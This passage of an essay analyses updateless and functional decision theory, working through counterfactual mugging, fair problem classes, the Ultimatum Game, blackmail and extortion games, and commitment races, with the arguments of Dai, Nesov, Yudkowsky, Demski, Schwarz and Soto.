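| EDT and CDT | Yes | Acts |
| UDT 1.0 | No | Outputs for the input received |
| FDT, equation of 2017 | No | Outputs for the input received |
| UDT 1.1 | No | Whole policies |
| FDT, on Arbital and in the footnote | No | Whole policies |

UDT and FDT still differ over logical conditioning. Soares has written that Dai doesn't endorse FDT's reliance on causal diagrams, and that Dai hopes an agent that is unsure of logical facts can get the same results through evidential conditioning.

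The entry names Dai and Vladimir Nesov as coinventors of the theory. Dai's claim is secure, but Nesov's is harder to assess, because LessWrong's article says that Dai invented it, and Soares and Fallenstein also credit Dai alone. Nesov did devise counterfactual mugging, the first problem that Dai's post works through, and he took part in the discussions that Dai said he had drawn on. Yudkowsky was in those discussions too, so his account carries some weight, but the written record doesn't establish that Nesov coinvented the theory.

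The idea of choosing policies also predates the forum. Soares and Fallenstein trace it to the philosopher David Gauthier in 1994, and note that in 2010 Christopher Meacham proposed a procedure similar to Dai's. They credit Yudkowsky and the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, working independently, with the other half of UDT, evaluating the logical output of an algorithm.

That division suggests one reading of the entry's phrase "the second major update after the invention of timeless decision theory". TDT's logical outputs would be the first advance on the standard theories, and choosing policies would be the second. Read literally, though, the phrase places two updates after TDT, which might be UDT 1.0 and then the move to whole policies. The entry doesn't say what the first update was, so both readings are guesses.

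### Acting against what you know

Once the traveller reaches town, she knows that she is safe and that paying will gain her nothing more. Some causal theorists, including Simon Burgess and James Joyce, conclude that she should keep the money. As in Newcomb's problem, they can grant that it would have been rational for her to commit earlier to paying.

In his Oxford thesis, *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, Barnett defends a causal theory that chooses policies, but he takes the worry seriously. He grants that refusing to condition on observations is counterintuitive, but argues that no theory can account properly for predictors and simulations without it, and that it is an advantage when an agent has to give reliable assurances. Soares and Fallenstein add that the agent behaves as if it couldn't tell whether it was really making the observation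 or was only part of someone's prediction of its behavior.

Yudkowsky and Soares direct the complaint at evidential agents instead. An evidential agent facing the transparent boxes would pay for a blindfold, because it takes only one box when it can't see the million. They find it alarming that a rational agent should expect to lose by learning something true. An agent that sticks to its best policy doesn't need the blindfold.

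None of this gives the traveller a reason to pay based on what she believes once she is in town, and Burgess and Joyce can continue to disagree on that basis. But they have to accept that travellers who take their advice seldom reach town.

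## Counterfactual mugging and fair tests of a decision theory

Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*, describes a problem in which the people who pay get nothing in return, unlike the travellers in Parfit's hitchhiker, who get a lift into town. Omega, which never lies, tells you that it has just tossed a fair coin. If the coin had landed heads, it would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would hand over $100 on tails. The coin landed tails, and Omega asks for the $100.

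Before the toss, the two policies are worth

$$\text{pay: } \tfrac12(10{,}000)-\tfrac12(100)=4{,}950 \qquad\qquad \text{refuse: } 0$$

After the coin has landed tails, paying costs you $100 and refusing costs nothing.

Nesov rules out the easy ways of making these agree. You had no warning, so you couldn't sign a contract that fines you $1,000 for refusing, and you will never meet Omega again. He also stipulates that the coin is deterministic, so that if quantum mechanics describes many branching worlds, the coin lands tails in nearly all of them.

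A reader of Nesov's post suggested an everyday version. A company is selling the last two tickets in a $10,000 lottery for $100 each, and your neighbour Bob buys one for you while you are out. The ticket loses, and Bob wants his $100 back. Some readers thought you owed it to him, since the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. Others pointed out that you have to keep living next to Bob, and that he never made your winnings depend on whether you would have repaid him.

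Updateful TDT takes one box in Newcomb's problem and pays the driver, but it refuses to pay Omega here. In its causal diagram, the node for "what I do when asked for $100" has arrows to the payment and to Omega's prediction. The prediction matters only if the coin lands heads, and the agent has already updated to certainty that it landed tails. It therefore values paying at minus $100 and refusing at zero. If the agent instead kept the probability of heads at 50%, the same diagram would give paying an expected value of $4,950, so the theories disagree here only because one of them updates on the coin.

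### The argument for paying

The case for handing over the money has three premises:

1. Before any coin falls, an agent that expects such offers does best to become an agent that pays.
2. A rational agent should not need to bind its later self. If a theory recommends an act that it would earlier have paid to prevent, the theory is at fault.
3. Seeing tails tells the agent nothing that its plan hadn't already allowed for.

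So the agent should pay, whether or not it ever had a chance to commit itself.

A causal theorist can accept the first premise, which is the calculation above. For the second, Arbital's introduction for philosophers draws a comparison with people who pay $1 to throw a switch and then another $1 to throw it back, which behavioural economists treat as a sign of irrationality. New information can change anyone's mind, but a rational agent shouldn't be able to predict the reversal.

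The argument depends mainly on the second premise, because the first doesn't cover Nesov's case. Suppose a causal agent gains the power to rewrite itself at 7am. It will want to cooperate with predictors that learn about it after 7am, since its rewriting causes what they find, but it sees no gain in cooperating with predictors that scanned its brain at 6am. Logical decision theorists call the resulting algorithm "Son-of-CDT". Self-modification alone therefore gives no reason to pay to someone whom Omega studied and surprised before they had thought about such problems.

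It is also not enough for a theory to endorse itself. Arbital acknowledges that an agent that always takes the first option in alphabetical order would choose to keep its rule, because "Alphabetical Decision Theory" comes before "Causal" and "Logical".

In a 2009 comment on Dai's theory, Yudkowsky acknowledged that the argument was strong. He wrote that paying is the consistent behaviour for an agent that expects counterfactual muggings, and that "we may have to accept it" unless someone found a simpler algorithm that produced the same behaviour. But he called this "a huge bullet to bite even by my standards" because of how it affects reasoning about one's own existence.

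His example is another coin toss. On tails, you wake in a red room. On heads, one copy of you wakes in a red room and a googolplex of copies, an enormous number, wake in green rooms. You wake and see red. If you think of yourself as a random pick from all the copies that exist, you would almost certainly not see red on heads, so you should be almost sure of tails. An updateless agent bets as though the chance were still 50%, because a plan for what to do on seeing red affects only one copy either way. Yudkowsky concluded that one must either reject this random-pick reasoning altogether or accept the self-indication assumption, which gives more weight to worlds with more observers. Under that assumption, the extra weight on heads cancels out the low chance of being the copy in the red room.

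Dai replied that Nesov deserved the credit for the no-update solution and said he himself had only stated it more clearly. Nesov said he had been talking about the approach for months and had built the problem to show where it applies. This exchange strengthens Nesov's claim to have coinvented the theory.

### Knowing which world you are in

The objection to paying is that you already know the coin landed tails. People who take one box in Newcomb's problem get a million dollars, but people who pay in Nesov's problem end up $100 poorer than those who refuse, and nobody is richer for it. Yudkowsky often says that rational agents should win and should not be attached to any particular ritual of thought. A critic can reply that the way to win here is to keep the $100.

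The critic already agrees that you would have lost $10,000 on heads and thinks it irrelevant, so a better reply than repeating this is to change the problem. In the new version, Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if you would also have paid on the other side. An agent that updates refuses either way and gets nothing, while an agent that pays either way ends up with $9,900. A TDT agent might treat two such similar requests as a single output and pay, but Omega can prevent that by asking for $200 on one side. The example shows that updating can leave you worse off however the coin lands, though it doesn't quite settle Nesov's original case, where an agent that refuses does come out ahead on tails.

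Another reply is that you might be inside Omega's prediction. If Omega predicts people by simulating them in detail, then someone who seems to see tails may be the simulation, and their answer determines whether a real person gets $10,000. That would give even an updateful agent a reason to pay, provided it cares about the real person. But the problem doesn't require Omega to make its predictions using simulations detailed enough to wonder whether they are simulated.

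Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, traces the disagreement to the standard used to judge a decision theory. An agent that chooses the way of deciding with the best results by its present estimate will choose updatelessness for the future. If it instead chooses the one that will look best by the estimate it holds when it acts, it will keep the theory it started with. Demski thinks the second test is circular, because a version of it would vindicate any theory. That seems right, but the first test also gives one moment priority over others, and a committed causal decision theorist will ask why the earlier estimate should govern the later act.

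### Where the one half comes from

A LessWrong post of July 2009, *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability*, asked where the 0.5 in Nesov's sum comes from. It matters a good deal. If the prior probability of heads is $h$, paying is worth

$$10{,}000\,h-100\,(1-h)$$

which is positive whenever $h$ is above about 1%. The updateful agent uses the same formula with $h=0$.

An updateless agent's prior also has to include others it might meet besides Omega. One of Nesov's readers invented No-mega, which gives $10,000 to people who would have refused Omega, without asking them for anything. If the chance of meeting No-mega instead of Omega is $p$, then paying is worth $4{,}950(1-p)$ and refusing is worth $10{,}000p$, so paying is the better policy only while $p$ is below about 33%. An updateless agent can largely ignore No-mega because it was never very likely, but not because Omega has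 already appeared, as another reader argued. No-mega rewards the disposition to refuse whether or not Omega ever appears.

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) uses a coin of unknown bias to show that an updateless agent sometimes behaves as though it had updated. Omega asks you for $10 if the coin falls against you, and otherwise pays you $100 if you would have given the $10. Before the toss that counts, Omega lets you watch some practice tosses. You should use them as evidence exactly when Omega's prediction of your choice depends on them. If Omega considers only what you would do after the practice tosses you actually saw, the best policy is to estimate the bias from them and pay if the chance of losing is below 10/11. But if Omega considers what you would do after every possible run of practice tosses, and pays out with the overall probability that you would give up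 the $10, you should pay no matter what you saw, because planning to pay after any given run costs at most $10 and brings in $50 on average.

### A digit of pi

In 2024 Demski posed a harder case. Omega returns every week, forever, and asks for another $100 because of the same coin toss. Had the coin landed the other way, Omega would have given out $10,000 a week. Judged by the prior, the hundredth request is as good a deal as the first, so an updateless agent keeps paying $5,200 a year.

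Demski then replaces the coin with a binary digit of pi that the agent had not worked out beforehand. Unlike the coin, which could perhaps have landed differently, the digit could not have been different. An agent with a fixed prior still pays to benefit a world that it knows to be impossible.

Some readers said they would happily keep paying, and Demski admitted that the case mostly persuades people who already share his intuition. He came to prefer an example in which your prior gives a 50% chance that you will be born among lizards who richly reward anyone whose policy is to update. An updateless agent with that prior will refuse counterfactual muggings on Earth, even after it has clearly been born there. An agent needs a broad prior to learn, but a broad prior includes many scenarios like this one. Readers suggested that lizards who reward the opposite policy might cancel these out. Demski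 conceded that he had overstated how surely the problem arises, but he doubted that everything would cancel.

The example also qualifies Arbital's statement that updateless theories are "Counterfactually Muggable". Whether an updateless agent pays depends on its prior, which the theory doesn't specify. This is a bigger problem for an agent with limited computing power. As Demski and colleagues note, its early beliefs about mathematics can be almost anything because it hasn't had time to think, so what it would have committed to at the start may be a poor guide.

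Demski's remedy is "open-minded" updatelessness. LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, which he edited in May 2026, describes it as allowing some changes in the probabilities "without fully updating on evidence". The original proposal, from July 2023, let an agent revise its prior when it thinks of new possibilities or reflects on how priors ought to be set. In Demski's 2024 version, an agent whose fully updated beliefs at time $t$ are $P_t$ chooses the policy that is best according to $P_{f(t)}$, where $f(t)$ may lag behind $t$ but grows without limit. If $f(t)=t/2$, an agent that hears the result of a coin toss in week 20 will keep paying until week 40 and then stop. Even then, it would still pay on a coin whose result it had heard a week earlier.

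Demski's rule gives up the second premise of the argument for paying, because an agent that can foresee itself stopping in week 40 would like to bind itself to continue. Demski answers that this wish makes sense only if the agent trusts its prior, and it may have good reason not to. He imagines people building an AI to act on their own prior, which they have narrowed down to two candidates, one of which would lead to catastrophe. They would surely want the AI to find out which candidate is right and change its mind. A commenter objected that no general method can separate safe updates from updates that somebody will punish. Demski doesn't present his rule as a requirement of rationality, and I think this objection is a good reason not to.

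He also sketches a compromise in which the two possible worlds bargain. You have $500, and Omega will ask you for $100 five times. If you choose the number of payments $k$ that maximizes the product of your final wealth in the two worlds, $(500-100k)(500+10{,}000k)$, you pay twice. If you maximized your average wealth instead, you would pay all five times.

Demski and colleagues gave the first published proof that an agent using UDT 1.1 would want to keep its rule. For any policy that involves rewriting itself, the agent could produce the same outward behaviour without the rewriting, for instance by pretending to operate on its own circuits. If payoffs depend only on outward behaviour, the two policies are equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. The proof for UDT 1.0 needs several more assumptions, including that the agent can judge how good its later choice will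 be before it knows what that choice is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing the value of your next chess move before you have found the move.

In 2026 Demski reconsidered how far updating can be defended. He proposed testing a decision theory by running it through a whole problem and averaging the results, and counting the test only if the agent's beliefs match what actually happens. If Omega may ask what an agent would do on seeing something that never occurs, paying gives the best results. If Omega may imagine only agents who know that they might be imaginary, updateful agents also have what they need to choose well. He also allowed that an agent might refuse to pay because it cares only about the real world, so that learning how the coin landed tells it something about what it values. He says he has not fully worked out this last idea.

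### Three classes of fair problem

The proof for UDT 1.1 works only if nobody punishes an agent for how it thinks. Arbital's *Fair problem class* uses this condition to define fairness, so payoffs may depend on an agent's choices and policies but not directly on its algorithm. For example, paying $10 to anyone who chooses X over Y is fair, but paying only those who chose X because it comes first in the alphabet is not.

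Decision theories differ on which problems are fair. Under CDT, a problem is fair if the payoff depends only on the physical act. According to Arbital's entry on updateless theories, the payoff may also depend on how you behave given the inputs you actually got under updateful TDT, and on how you would behave given any input under an updateless theory.

| Problem | CDT | Updateful TDT | Updateless |
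|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary bet on a coin | Fair | Fair | Fair |
| Newcomb's problem | Unfair | Fair | Fair |
| Counterfactual mugging | Unfair | Unfair | Fair |
| $10 for choosing X alphabetically | Unfair | Unfair | Unfair |

The first column excludes Newcomb's problem because the contents of the box depend on a prediction. The second column includes it because Omega predicts your response to the situation you are actually in. In counterfactual mugging, someone who sees heads gets a payoff that depends on what they would have done if they had seen tails, an input they never received. An updateful agent that sees tails has no grounds for complaint, since its payoff depends only on whether it hands over the money.

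The middle class of problems is less clear-cut than the table suggests. In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, someone who would take both boxes on seeing the million never sees it, so their payoff depends on how they would respond to an input they didn't get. A one-boxer does see the million, and their payoff depends on how they respond to it.

### Joyce's defence of the two-boxer

In James Joyce's example, Rachel takes both boxes and Irene takes one. Asked why she isn't rich, Rachel can answer that she knew she was the type who takes the extra money, and that the predictor knew it too, so $1,000 was the most she could get whatever she did. Rachel never had the million dollars available to her that Irene had, and "there is nothing she can do now to alter her type".

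Arbital first answers that Omega isn't prejudiced, because it fills the box for anyone who takes only that box, even someone who does so for alphabetical reasons. A being called Omicron, by contrast, would be prejudiced because it hits causal agents with a sledgehammer whatever they choose. Arbital also answers that Rachel is still working out her type as she says she can't change it. She could be a one-boxer in the same sense that any of us could choose a better action than the one we take. The prediction is in the past, but Arbital borrows an example from the writer Gary Drescher in which raising your hand today settles whether the universe a billion years ago was in a state that would lead to your raising it.

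I think the point about prejudice misses Joyce's main claim. He needs only that Rachel and Irene had different options when they chose, so that comparing their winnings doesn't compare their choices. This can be true even if Omega doesn't care about Rachel's reasons. Schwarz agrees with Joyce and accepts that most people who choose rationally in such a case leave with $1,000. Whether Rachel and Irene faced the same problem depends on whether a problem consists of Omega's rules or of the options available at the moment of choice. The definition of fairness assumes that it consists of the rules.

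Arbital says only that each wider class of fair problems "comes very close to dominating" the narrower one. If the wider class fully contained the narrower one, logical decision theorists would do well wherever causal ones do and in other places besides, but Arbital gives a counterexample. Suppose there is a $20 bill in the street, and two days ago Omega bombed an orphanage if the LDT algorithm in particular would pick it up. The causal agent takes the $20 and considers the problem fair, because it believes an LDT agent would have got the same result from the same physical act. An LDT agent considers the problem grossly unfair, because Omega's rule singles out its algorithm.

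### An agent that simulates its predictor

In Agent Simulates Predictor, which Dai credits to Drescher, the player of Newcomb's game has much more computing power than the predictor. The player can run the predictor's whole calculation, learn what is in the opaque box before choosing, and then take both boxes. The predictor can't simulate the player, but it can work out by general reasoning that the player will take both boxes, so it leaves the opaque box empty. A player too weak to run the simulation might have got the million dollars.

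*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* covers a version of Newcomb's problem in which the player and the predictor both reason by formal proof. A commenter noted that the player's system can't prove that the predictor's system is consistent, so the player has no guarantee that the prediction will match its choice, and one could argue that taking both boxes is right. But the commenter found it worrying that the player can prove that taking one box yields nothing and can't prove that it yields a million.

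People disagree about whether this is a fair test. The predictor responds only to behaviour, as Omega does, but it may mispredict agents above a certain complexity, so an agent's internal workings can affect its payoff. One contributor to a LessWrong discussion had defined three equivalent classes of fair problem for UDT and found that this problem fitted none of them. Another thought it would be fair if the game were one of a long series, because a predictor that learns from past rounds would learn to predict what the agent does, whatever the agent's source code.

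Dai doubted that the question was worth asking. He would call a problem fair if it captures some aspect of a real one, and he thinks this one does. In his example, a person and a powerful UDT agent each write down a number from 0 to 10 and get that many dollars if the numbers sum to no more than 10. The person writes 9, expecting the agent to predict this, and the agent does and writes 1. Dai would look for the theory that makes the best trade-offs across the problems we actually expect to face, rather than define a class of fair problems. That is sensible advice for choosing a theory, but we still need a definition of fairness. Demski and colleagues think that any proof that an agent will keep its decision rule must assume some kind of fairness, because otherwise the world could punish agents for keeping it.

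## Unfair offers and blackmail

According to Arbital's entry, updateless agents refuse bad bargains in the Ultimatum Game and resist simple forms of blackmail. But the UDT agent in Dai's example accepts $1 out of $10. Whether an updateless agent refuses an unfair offer or a threat depends on who can predict whom, and on how the other side reacts when it foresees a refusal.

### Holding out for nine dollars

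Yudkowsky (2016), in *Ultimatum Game*, considers two strangers who play the game once for $10. Suppose offers come in whole dollars. A causal responder offered $1 accepts, because refusing would leave it with nothing. An evidential responder also accepts, because it has already seen the offer, so refusing would give it no new evidence about the offer's size. A proposer who knows this offers $1 and keeps $9.

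An updateless responder compares policies. Suppose it faces a causal proposer who can work out its answer to every possible offer. The policy "accept anything" then earns $1, "refuse anything below $5" earns $5, and "refuse anything below $9" earns $9. The responder picks the last of these. The proposer foresees that a lower offer will get it nothing, so it offers $9 and keeps $1.

Refusing a low offer only works if the proposer has some idea of the responder's policy. Otherwise, refusing $1 can't raise anyone's offer, and an updateless responder does best to accept it. When proposers do predict responders, "refuses bad bargains" understates the result, because the updateless player takes nearly everything. It also takes nearly everything as the proposer, by offering a causal responder $1.

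The same tactic works in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where two players each choose to cooperate or defect in every round. They get $2 each if both cooperate and $1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $3 and the other player gets nothing. In Arbital's example, a logical agent tells a causal one: "If you cooperate every round, I will cooperate in two rounds out of three, and if you ever defect, I will defect from then on." The causal agent earns $4 every three rounds if it complies and $3 if it rebels, so it complies, and the logical agent earns $7.

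### Two players who hold out

Two logical agents who can predict each other can't both get $9. The responder would like to commit to refusing anything lower, and the proposer would like to commit to offering $1. If both carry out these plans, neither gets anything. Arbital calls this "precommitment warfare". The policy formula doesn't resolve this, because each player's best policy depends on the other's and neither chooses first.

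Yudkowsky has an informal proposal for this case. It starts with a responder who thinks $5 is fair, perhaps because that is each player's Shapley value, a standard way of dividing a joint gain according to what each party contributes. A responder who refused everything below $5 would get nothing from a proposer who sincerely thought $4.99 was fair. But a responder who accepted everything below $5 would only get low offers. So the responder always accepts $5 or more, and accepts a lower offer of $q$ dollars with probability

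$$p=\left(\frac{5}{10-q}\right)^{1.01}$$

For a $4 offer, this comes to about 83%. The proposer keeps $6 if the responder accepts, so it expects about $4.98, slightly less than the $5 it would get from a fair offer. The responder expects about $3.32. (Both figures are a cent higher without rounding the probability first.)

To see what the exponent does, multiply $p$ by the proposer's share:

$$(10-q)\,p=5\left(\frac{5}{10-q}\right)^{0.01}$$

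If the exponent in the rule were exactly 1, the proposer would get $5 on average from any offer up to $5 and would have no reason to prefer a fair one. The extra 0.01 makes its expected gain fall slightly as its offer gets lower. An exponent of 2 would be a stronger deterrent, since a $4 offer would then earn the proposer only $4.17 on average, but the responder would also turn down many more deals. With 1.01, small honest disagreements about what is fair rarely prevent a deal, since the responder accepts an offer of $4.99 about 99.8% of the time.

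Human responders are harsher than this. The table compares the rule with acceptance rates from an experimental paper that Yudkowsky cites.

| Offer | Rule: chance of acceptance | Rule: proposer expects | People: chance of acceptance | People: proposer expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | 96% | $4.80 |
| $4 | 83% | $4.99 | 79% | $4.74 |
| $3 | 71% | $4.98 | 45% | $3.15 |
| $2 | 62% | $4.98 | 27% | $2.16 |
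| $1 | 55% | $4.97 | 20% | $1.80 |

Yudkowsky suggests that people may be harsh because some responders are pushovers. Suppose you accept $3 with 70% probability, so a proposer who offers it expects $4.90. If more than 1 in 14 responders would instead accept $3 with 90% probability, offering $3 to everyone beats offering $5. With the exponent of 1.01, the threshold falls to about 1 in 78. The gentle slope therefore deters low offers only where nearly everyone follows the rule or a harsher one.

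People also accept $2 much more readily when they know the proposer couldn't have offered more. An agent that chooses policies would do the same, because refusing can't improve an offer that is already the highest possible. Yudkowsky sees this as a sign that people act somewhat like agents who understand each other's algorithms. It is weak evidence, since ordinary resentment of a deliberate slight would produce the same pattern.

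Yudkowsky acknowledges that nobody has derived the acceptance rule from logical decision theory, which specifies neither the fair amount nor the exponent. He proposed the rule after Stuart Armstrong proved that a bargaining scheme can't both avoid all waste and leave nobody with a reason to lie about what they want. The rule allows some waste in order to remove the incentive to lie. After a $4 offer, the players' expected combined payoff is about $8.32 of the $10.

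### Bargaining with a rock

Suppose the responder is a machine that refuses anything below $9 and does no reasoning. The proposer can have $1 or nothing. Yudkowsky would offer the machine $9 at most 55% of the time, which limits the machine's expected gain to $4.95. If proposers always gave in to such machines, any agent able to rewrite itself would have a reason to become one.

He makes an exception for natural obstacles. A farmer shouldn't turn down a harvest because the field yields an "unfair" amount of grain, since nobody designed the field to extract a concession.

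Two rocks with the same demand can therefore get different treatment. A natural one gets $9 every time, which is more than a logical agent gets from another logical agent. Defenders can reply that the game is then outside the fair problem class, because the payoff depends on what produced the behaviour. But bargaining with another logical agent is one of the main things the theory is supposed to be good for, so excluding it makes the claim that logical agents do best on fair problems much less interesting. The proposer also has to know where the rock came from, which is difficult in practice because anyone who builds one will try to make it look natural.

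### The termite letter

In Arbital's first example of resisting blackmail, the owner of an apartment complex receives a letter from someone known to be honest and good at predicting people. The sender asks for $1,000 and says that either the building has termites, which would cost about $1,000,000 to deal with, or the sender has predicted that the owner will pay, but not both.

An owner who follows evidential decision theory pays, because once the letter has arrived, paying is proof that there are no termites. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the tickle defense doesn't help, since even an owner with perfect self-knowledge would pay.

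Now compare the policies. Let $t$ be the chance of termites, and suppose the sender never makes a mistake and sends the letter whenever it would be true. An owner who would pay gets the letter only when the building is free of termites. An owner who would refuse gets it only when the building is infested. Their expected costs are

$$\text{pay: } 1{,}000{,}000\,t+1{,}000\,(1-t)\qquad\qquad \text{refuse: } 1{,}000{,}000\,t$$

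The policy of paying costs $1,000 in every termite-free case and never prevents any damage, so refusing is better unless termites are certain.

An owner who follows causal decision theory (CDT) also refuses to pay, because paying can't remove termites. The letter therefore gives no reason to prefer an updateless theory to CDT. It does show how updating hurts an evidential agent, which would refuse if it chose its policy before reading the letter. The letter isn't really blackmail, because the sender doesn't threaten to do anything.

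### Blackmailers who take no for an answer

Yudkowsky and Soares also describe a real threat, in which a blackmailer has a program that will publish a secret, costing her and her victim $1,000,000 each. Once it is running, only a $1,000 payment from the victim can stop it. She starts it only if she predicts that the victim will pay. Victims who follow causal or evidential decision theory pay once the program is running, so she targets them.

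An updateless victim compares the two policies before the threat. Paying costs $1,000, since the blackmailer will always target someone who pays. Refusing costs $1,000,000 whenever she wrongly predicts payment. If she makes that mistake with probability $e$, refusing is better as long as

$$1{,}000{,}000\,e<1{,}000$$

or $e<0.1\%$. At an error rate of 0.09%, the victim refuses even with the threat in hand, because that policy costs $900 on average. At 0.11% the victim pays. (Yudkowsky and Soares print 0.011%, apparently a slip.) So updateless agents do pay some blackmailers, namely those who are careless enough about whom they threaten.

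A more determined blackmailer causes worse trouble. Arbital's Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma uses the same payoffs as before but gives both players a third button, "Nuke", which costs each of them $100. Player 2 sees Player 1's move before choosing.

| | Player 2 defects | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 nukes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 defects** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | −100, −100 |
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | −100, −100 |
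| **Player 1 nukes** | −100, −100 | −100, −100 | −100, −100 |

If Player 1 follows causal decision theory and can predict Player 2, an updateless Player 2 extorts Player 1 by adopting the policy "defect if Player 1 cooperates, otherwise nuke". Player 1 would rather have nothing than lose $100, so it cooperates, and Player 2 gets $3. The entry mentions that updateless agents resist blackmail but omits that they would also practise it.

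Now suppose Player 1 is the extorter and wants Player 2 to cooperate whatever happens, so that Player 1 can defect and take $3. A simple extorter predicts Player 2's response to the threat and drops the threat if it expects a refusal. Against such an extorter, Player 2 does best to refuse, because the two then fall back on ordinary play and each gets $1 or $2.

A cleverer extorter predicts which policy Player 2 will choose and nukes in response to any policy except unconditional cooperation. Under the policy formula, unconditional cooperation now leads to $0 and every other policy leads to −$100, so Player 2 surrenders. The formula treats the extorter's rule as a fixed feature of the world, and surrender is the best policy against a fixed rule like this. This is why the entry claims resistance only to "simple forms" of blackmail.

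Logical decision theorists think a better theory would refuse the clever extorter too. Arbital suggests two ways this might work. One is for everyone to ignore threats in which the threatener would hurt itself in order to hurt you. This requires a definition of blackmail that people can't get around by changing their own desires. Otherwise, an extorter could say it simply enjoys nuking things and wants compensation for holding back.

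The other is to retaliate just often enough to make extortion unprofitable. Arbital suggests cooperating 98.8% of the time and nuking 1.2% of the time. If the victim nukes with probability $x$, the extorter expects

$$3(1-x)-100x=3-103x$$

This is less than the $2 it would get from mutual cooperation when $x$ is above 1/103, or about 0.97%. The suggested figure of 1.2% is slightly above this threshold and gives the extorter an expected payoff of about $1.76.

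That margin holds only if both players would cooperate without the extortion. If the extorter could otherwise expect only mutual defection and $1, the victim would have to nuke more than 1.94% of the time to deter extortion. Arbital also notes that a slight deterrent may fail if other victims give in. With these payoffs, if the extorter can't tell which potential victims will surrender, extortion becomes profitable again once about 19% of them do.

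Retaliation is also expensive for the victim, who expects to lose $1.20 if the extorter goes ahead anyway, a worse result than either surrender or mutual defection. Arbital acknowledges that a theory that sometimes does worse than mutual defection looks dysfunctional, because its followers might prefer not to know the other player's code. Deriving either kind of "no-blackmail equilibrium" from plausible first principles remains an open problem.

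### Refusing after the threat

Even against a simple blackmailer, an updateless agent may face a threat made by mistake. Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, thinks it would be "insane" to refuse then. In his example, you can keep a ruinous secret quiet by paying $1 once. You know you will never be in such a situation again, so refusing wouldn't build a useful reputation. He argues that it is irrelevant that people who refuse are seldom blackmailed, because you are already being blackmailed.

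Schwarz's example is a little unfair to functional decision theory. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, then by the calculation above, you should refuse to pay $1 only if the blackmailer wrongly targets fewer than one in a million of those who would refuse. If the blackmailer makes more mistakes than that, the theory also implies that you should pay. Schwarz's objection still applies to the rare people whom a nearly perfect predictor targets by mistake.

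A commenter, artifax, replied that such victims are too rare to matter. If the predictor is perfect, no refuser ever faces the threat, and if it is nearly perfect, refusers still do better on average. Schwarz accepts that selfish people who follow functional decision theory often do better across a population. But he judges a theory by its results in each decision problem, however the agent came to be in it, and by that test the person who pays $1 does better. He admits he can't prove this is the right test.

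Another reply, from the LessWrong user dxu, is that the person reading the threat may exist only in the blackmailer's prediction. On this view, which resembles a reply about counterfactual mugging, someone who refuses is probably hypothetical. Schwarz answers that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could change that.

Schwarz also doubts that followers of the theory always do better over a lifetime. He imagines someone who is deciding whether to have children and would be miserable with them. Their father probably faced the same choice and followed the same theory. If following the theory meant not having children, this person would probably not exist, so under the theory they should have children and be miserable. Artifax answered that if every generation reasons this way, the story requires an endless line of ancestors, since the first ancestor would have had no such reason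 to have children. That answer doesn't work for a family in which only the last two generations follow the theory.

Schwarz would rather change what agents want than adopt a new decision theory. A causal agent proud enough to prefer mutual ruin to submission will refuse blackmail, and blackmailers who know this will leave it alone. He thinks evolution may have given people such feelings. But this solution works equally well for extorters, because an agent that can acquire a taste for revenge can also acquire one for nuking. The Arbital entry raises this loophole as a concern.

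### Racing to commit

Martín Soto, who has worked with Demski on updatelessness, argues that it may worsen conflict between agents. His example is the game of Chicken, in which each player wants the other to back down and the worst outcome is that neither does. A player who waits to see whether the other is aggressive, and backs down if so, gives the other a reason to be aggressive. Each player is therefore tempted to commit to aggression early, before learning anything that might change their mind.

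Suppose a player gets $3 for standing firm while the other yields, $2 if both yield, $1 for yielding alone, and −$10 if both stand firm. Standing firm is the better policy for anyone whose prior gives the other player more than an 11/12 chance of yielding. Two updateless players who each put that chance at 95% will both stand firm, because that is the best policy by their own priors, and lose $10 each.

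*The Commitment Races problem* describes a similar danger. Becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, so agents have a strong incentive to do it as soon as possible. But the earlier an agent commits, the less it has thought about game theory or the agents it might meet.

Yudkowsky objects to the idea that updateless agents are afraid of information. He says an updateless agent can learn whatever it likes, because it responds to each new fact in the way its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agrees that the agent can learn, but says it is hard to decide in advance which facts should be allowed to change its actions. If an agent's behaviour depends on what the other player does, it can avoid a collision, but the other player can also exploit it. The best compromise depends on the agent's prior, and two agents with different priors may collide.

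The acceptance rule suggests a partial answer. In the Chicken example, if one player commits early to aggression and the other stands firm more than 1 time in 13, the aggressor earns less on average than the $2 from both yielding. But this again assumes that the players agree on what is fair, and Soto doubts that agents with different priors would.

Others have suggested letting agents update on the results of their own calculations but not on what they observe, so that they never have a reason to avoid thinking. Such an agent would give up the gains from some bets on mathematical facts, like the digit of pi in Demski's example. Soto doubts that the line between calculation and observation is sharp, and points out that other agents might not respect it. Dai, who has thought about commitment races on and off since 2009, is less confident than Yudkowsky that a good solution exists even in theory.

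Agents that can read each other's code have more information to act on. Arbital describes FairBot, a program that cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma if it can prove that the other program will cooperate. A result in logic called Löb's theorem implies that two FairBots will both find the proof and cooperate, rather than wait for each other forever. Yudkowsky takes results like this as a hopeful sign for bargaining. The Prisoner's Dilemma is easier than bargaining, though, because mutual cooperation is the obvious goal, whereas two bargainers may aim for different splits.

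The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent catastrophic failures of cooperation between powerful AIs, sees the same two possibilities. Such AIs might commit themselves by deploying subagents bound to instructions that others can inspect. Each could then agree to cooperate if the other has made the same commitment, but they could also lock in incompatible demands.

Economists have begun to study commitments of this kind between ordinary players. In *Smart contracts and reaction-function games*, Gudmundsson and Hougaard (2025) model players who use blockchain contracts to commit to rules for responding to one another. They identify rules that are safe and optimal in the games they study, and conclude that such contracts can help overcome distrust and free-riding. These players need a contract to bind them, whereas an updateless agent is supposed to keep to its policy without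 one.
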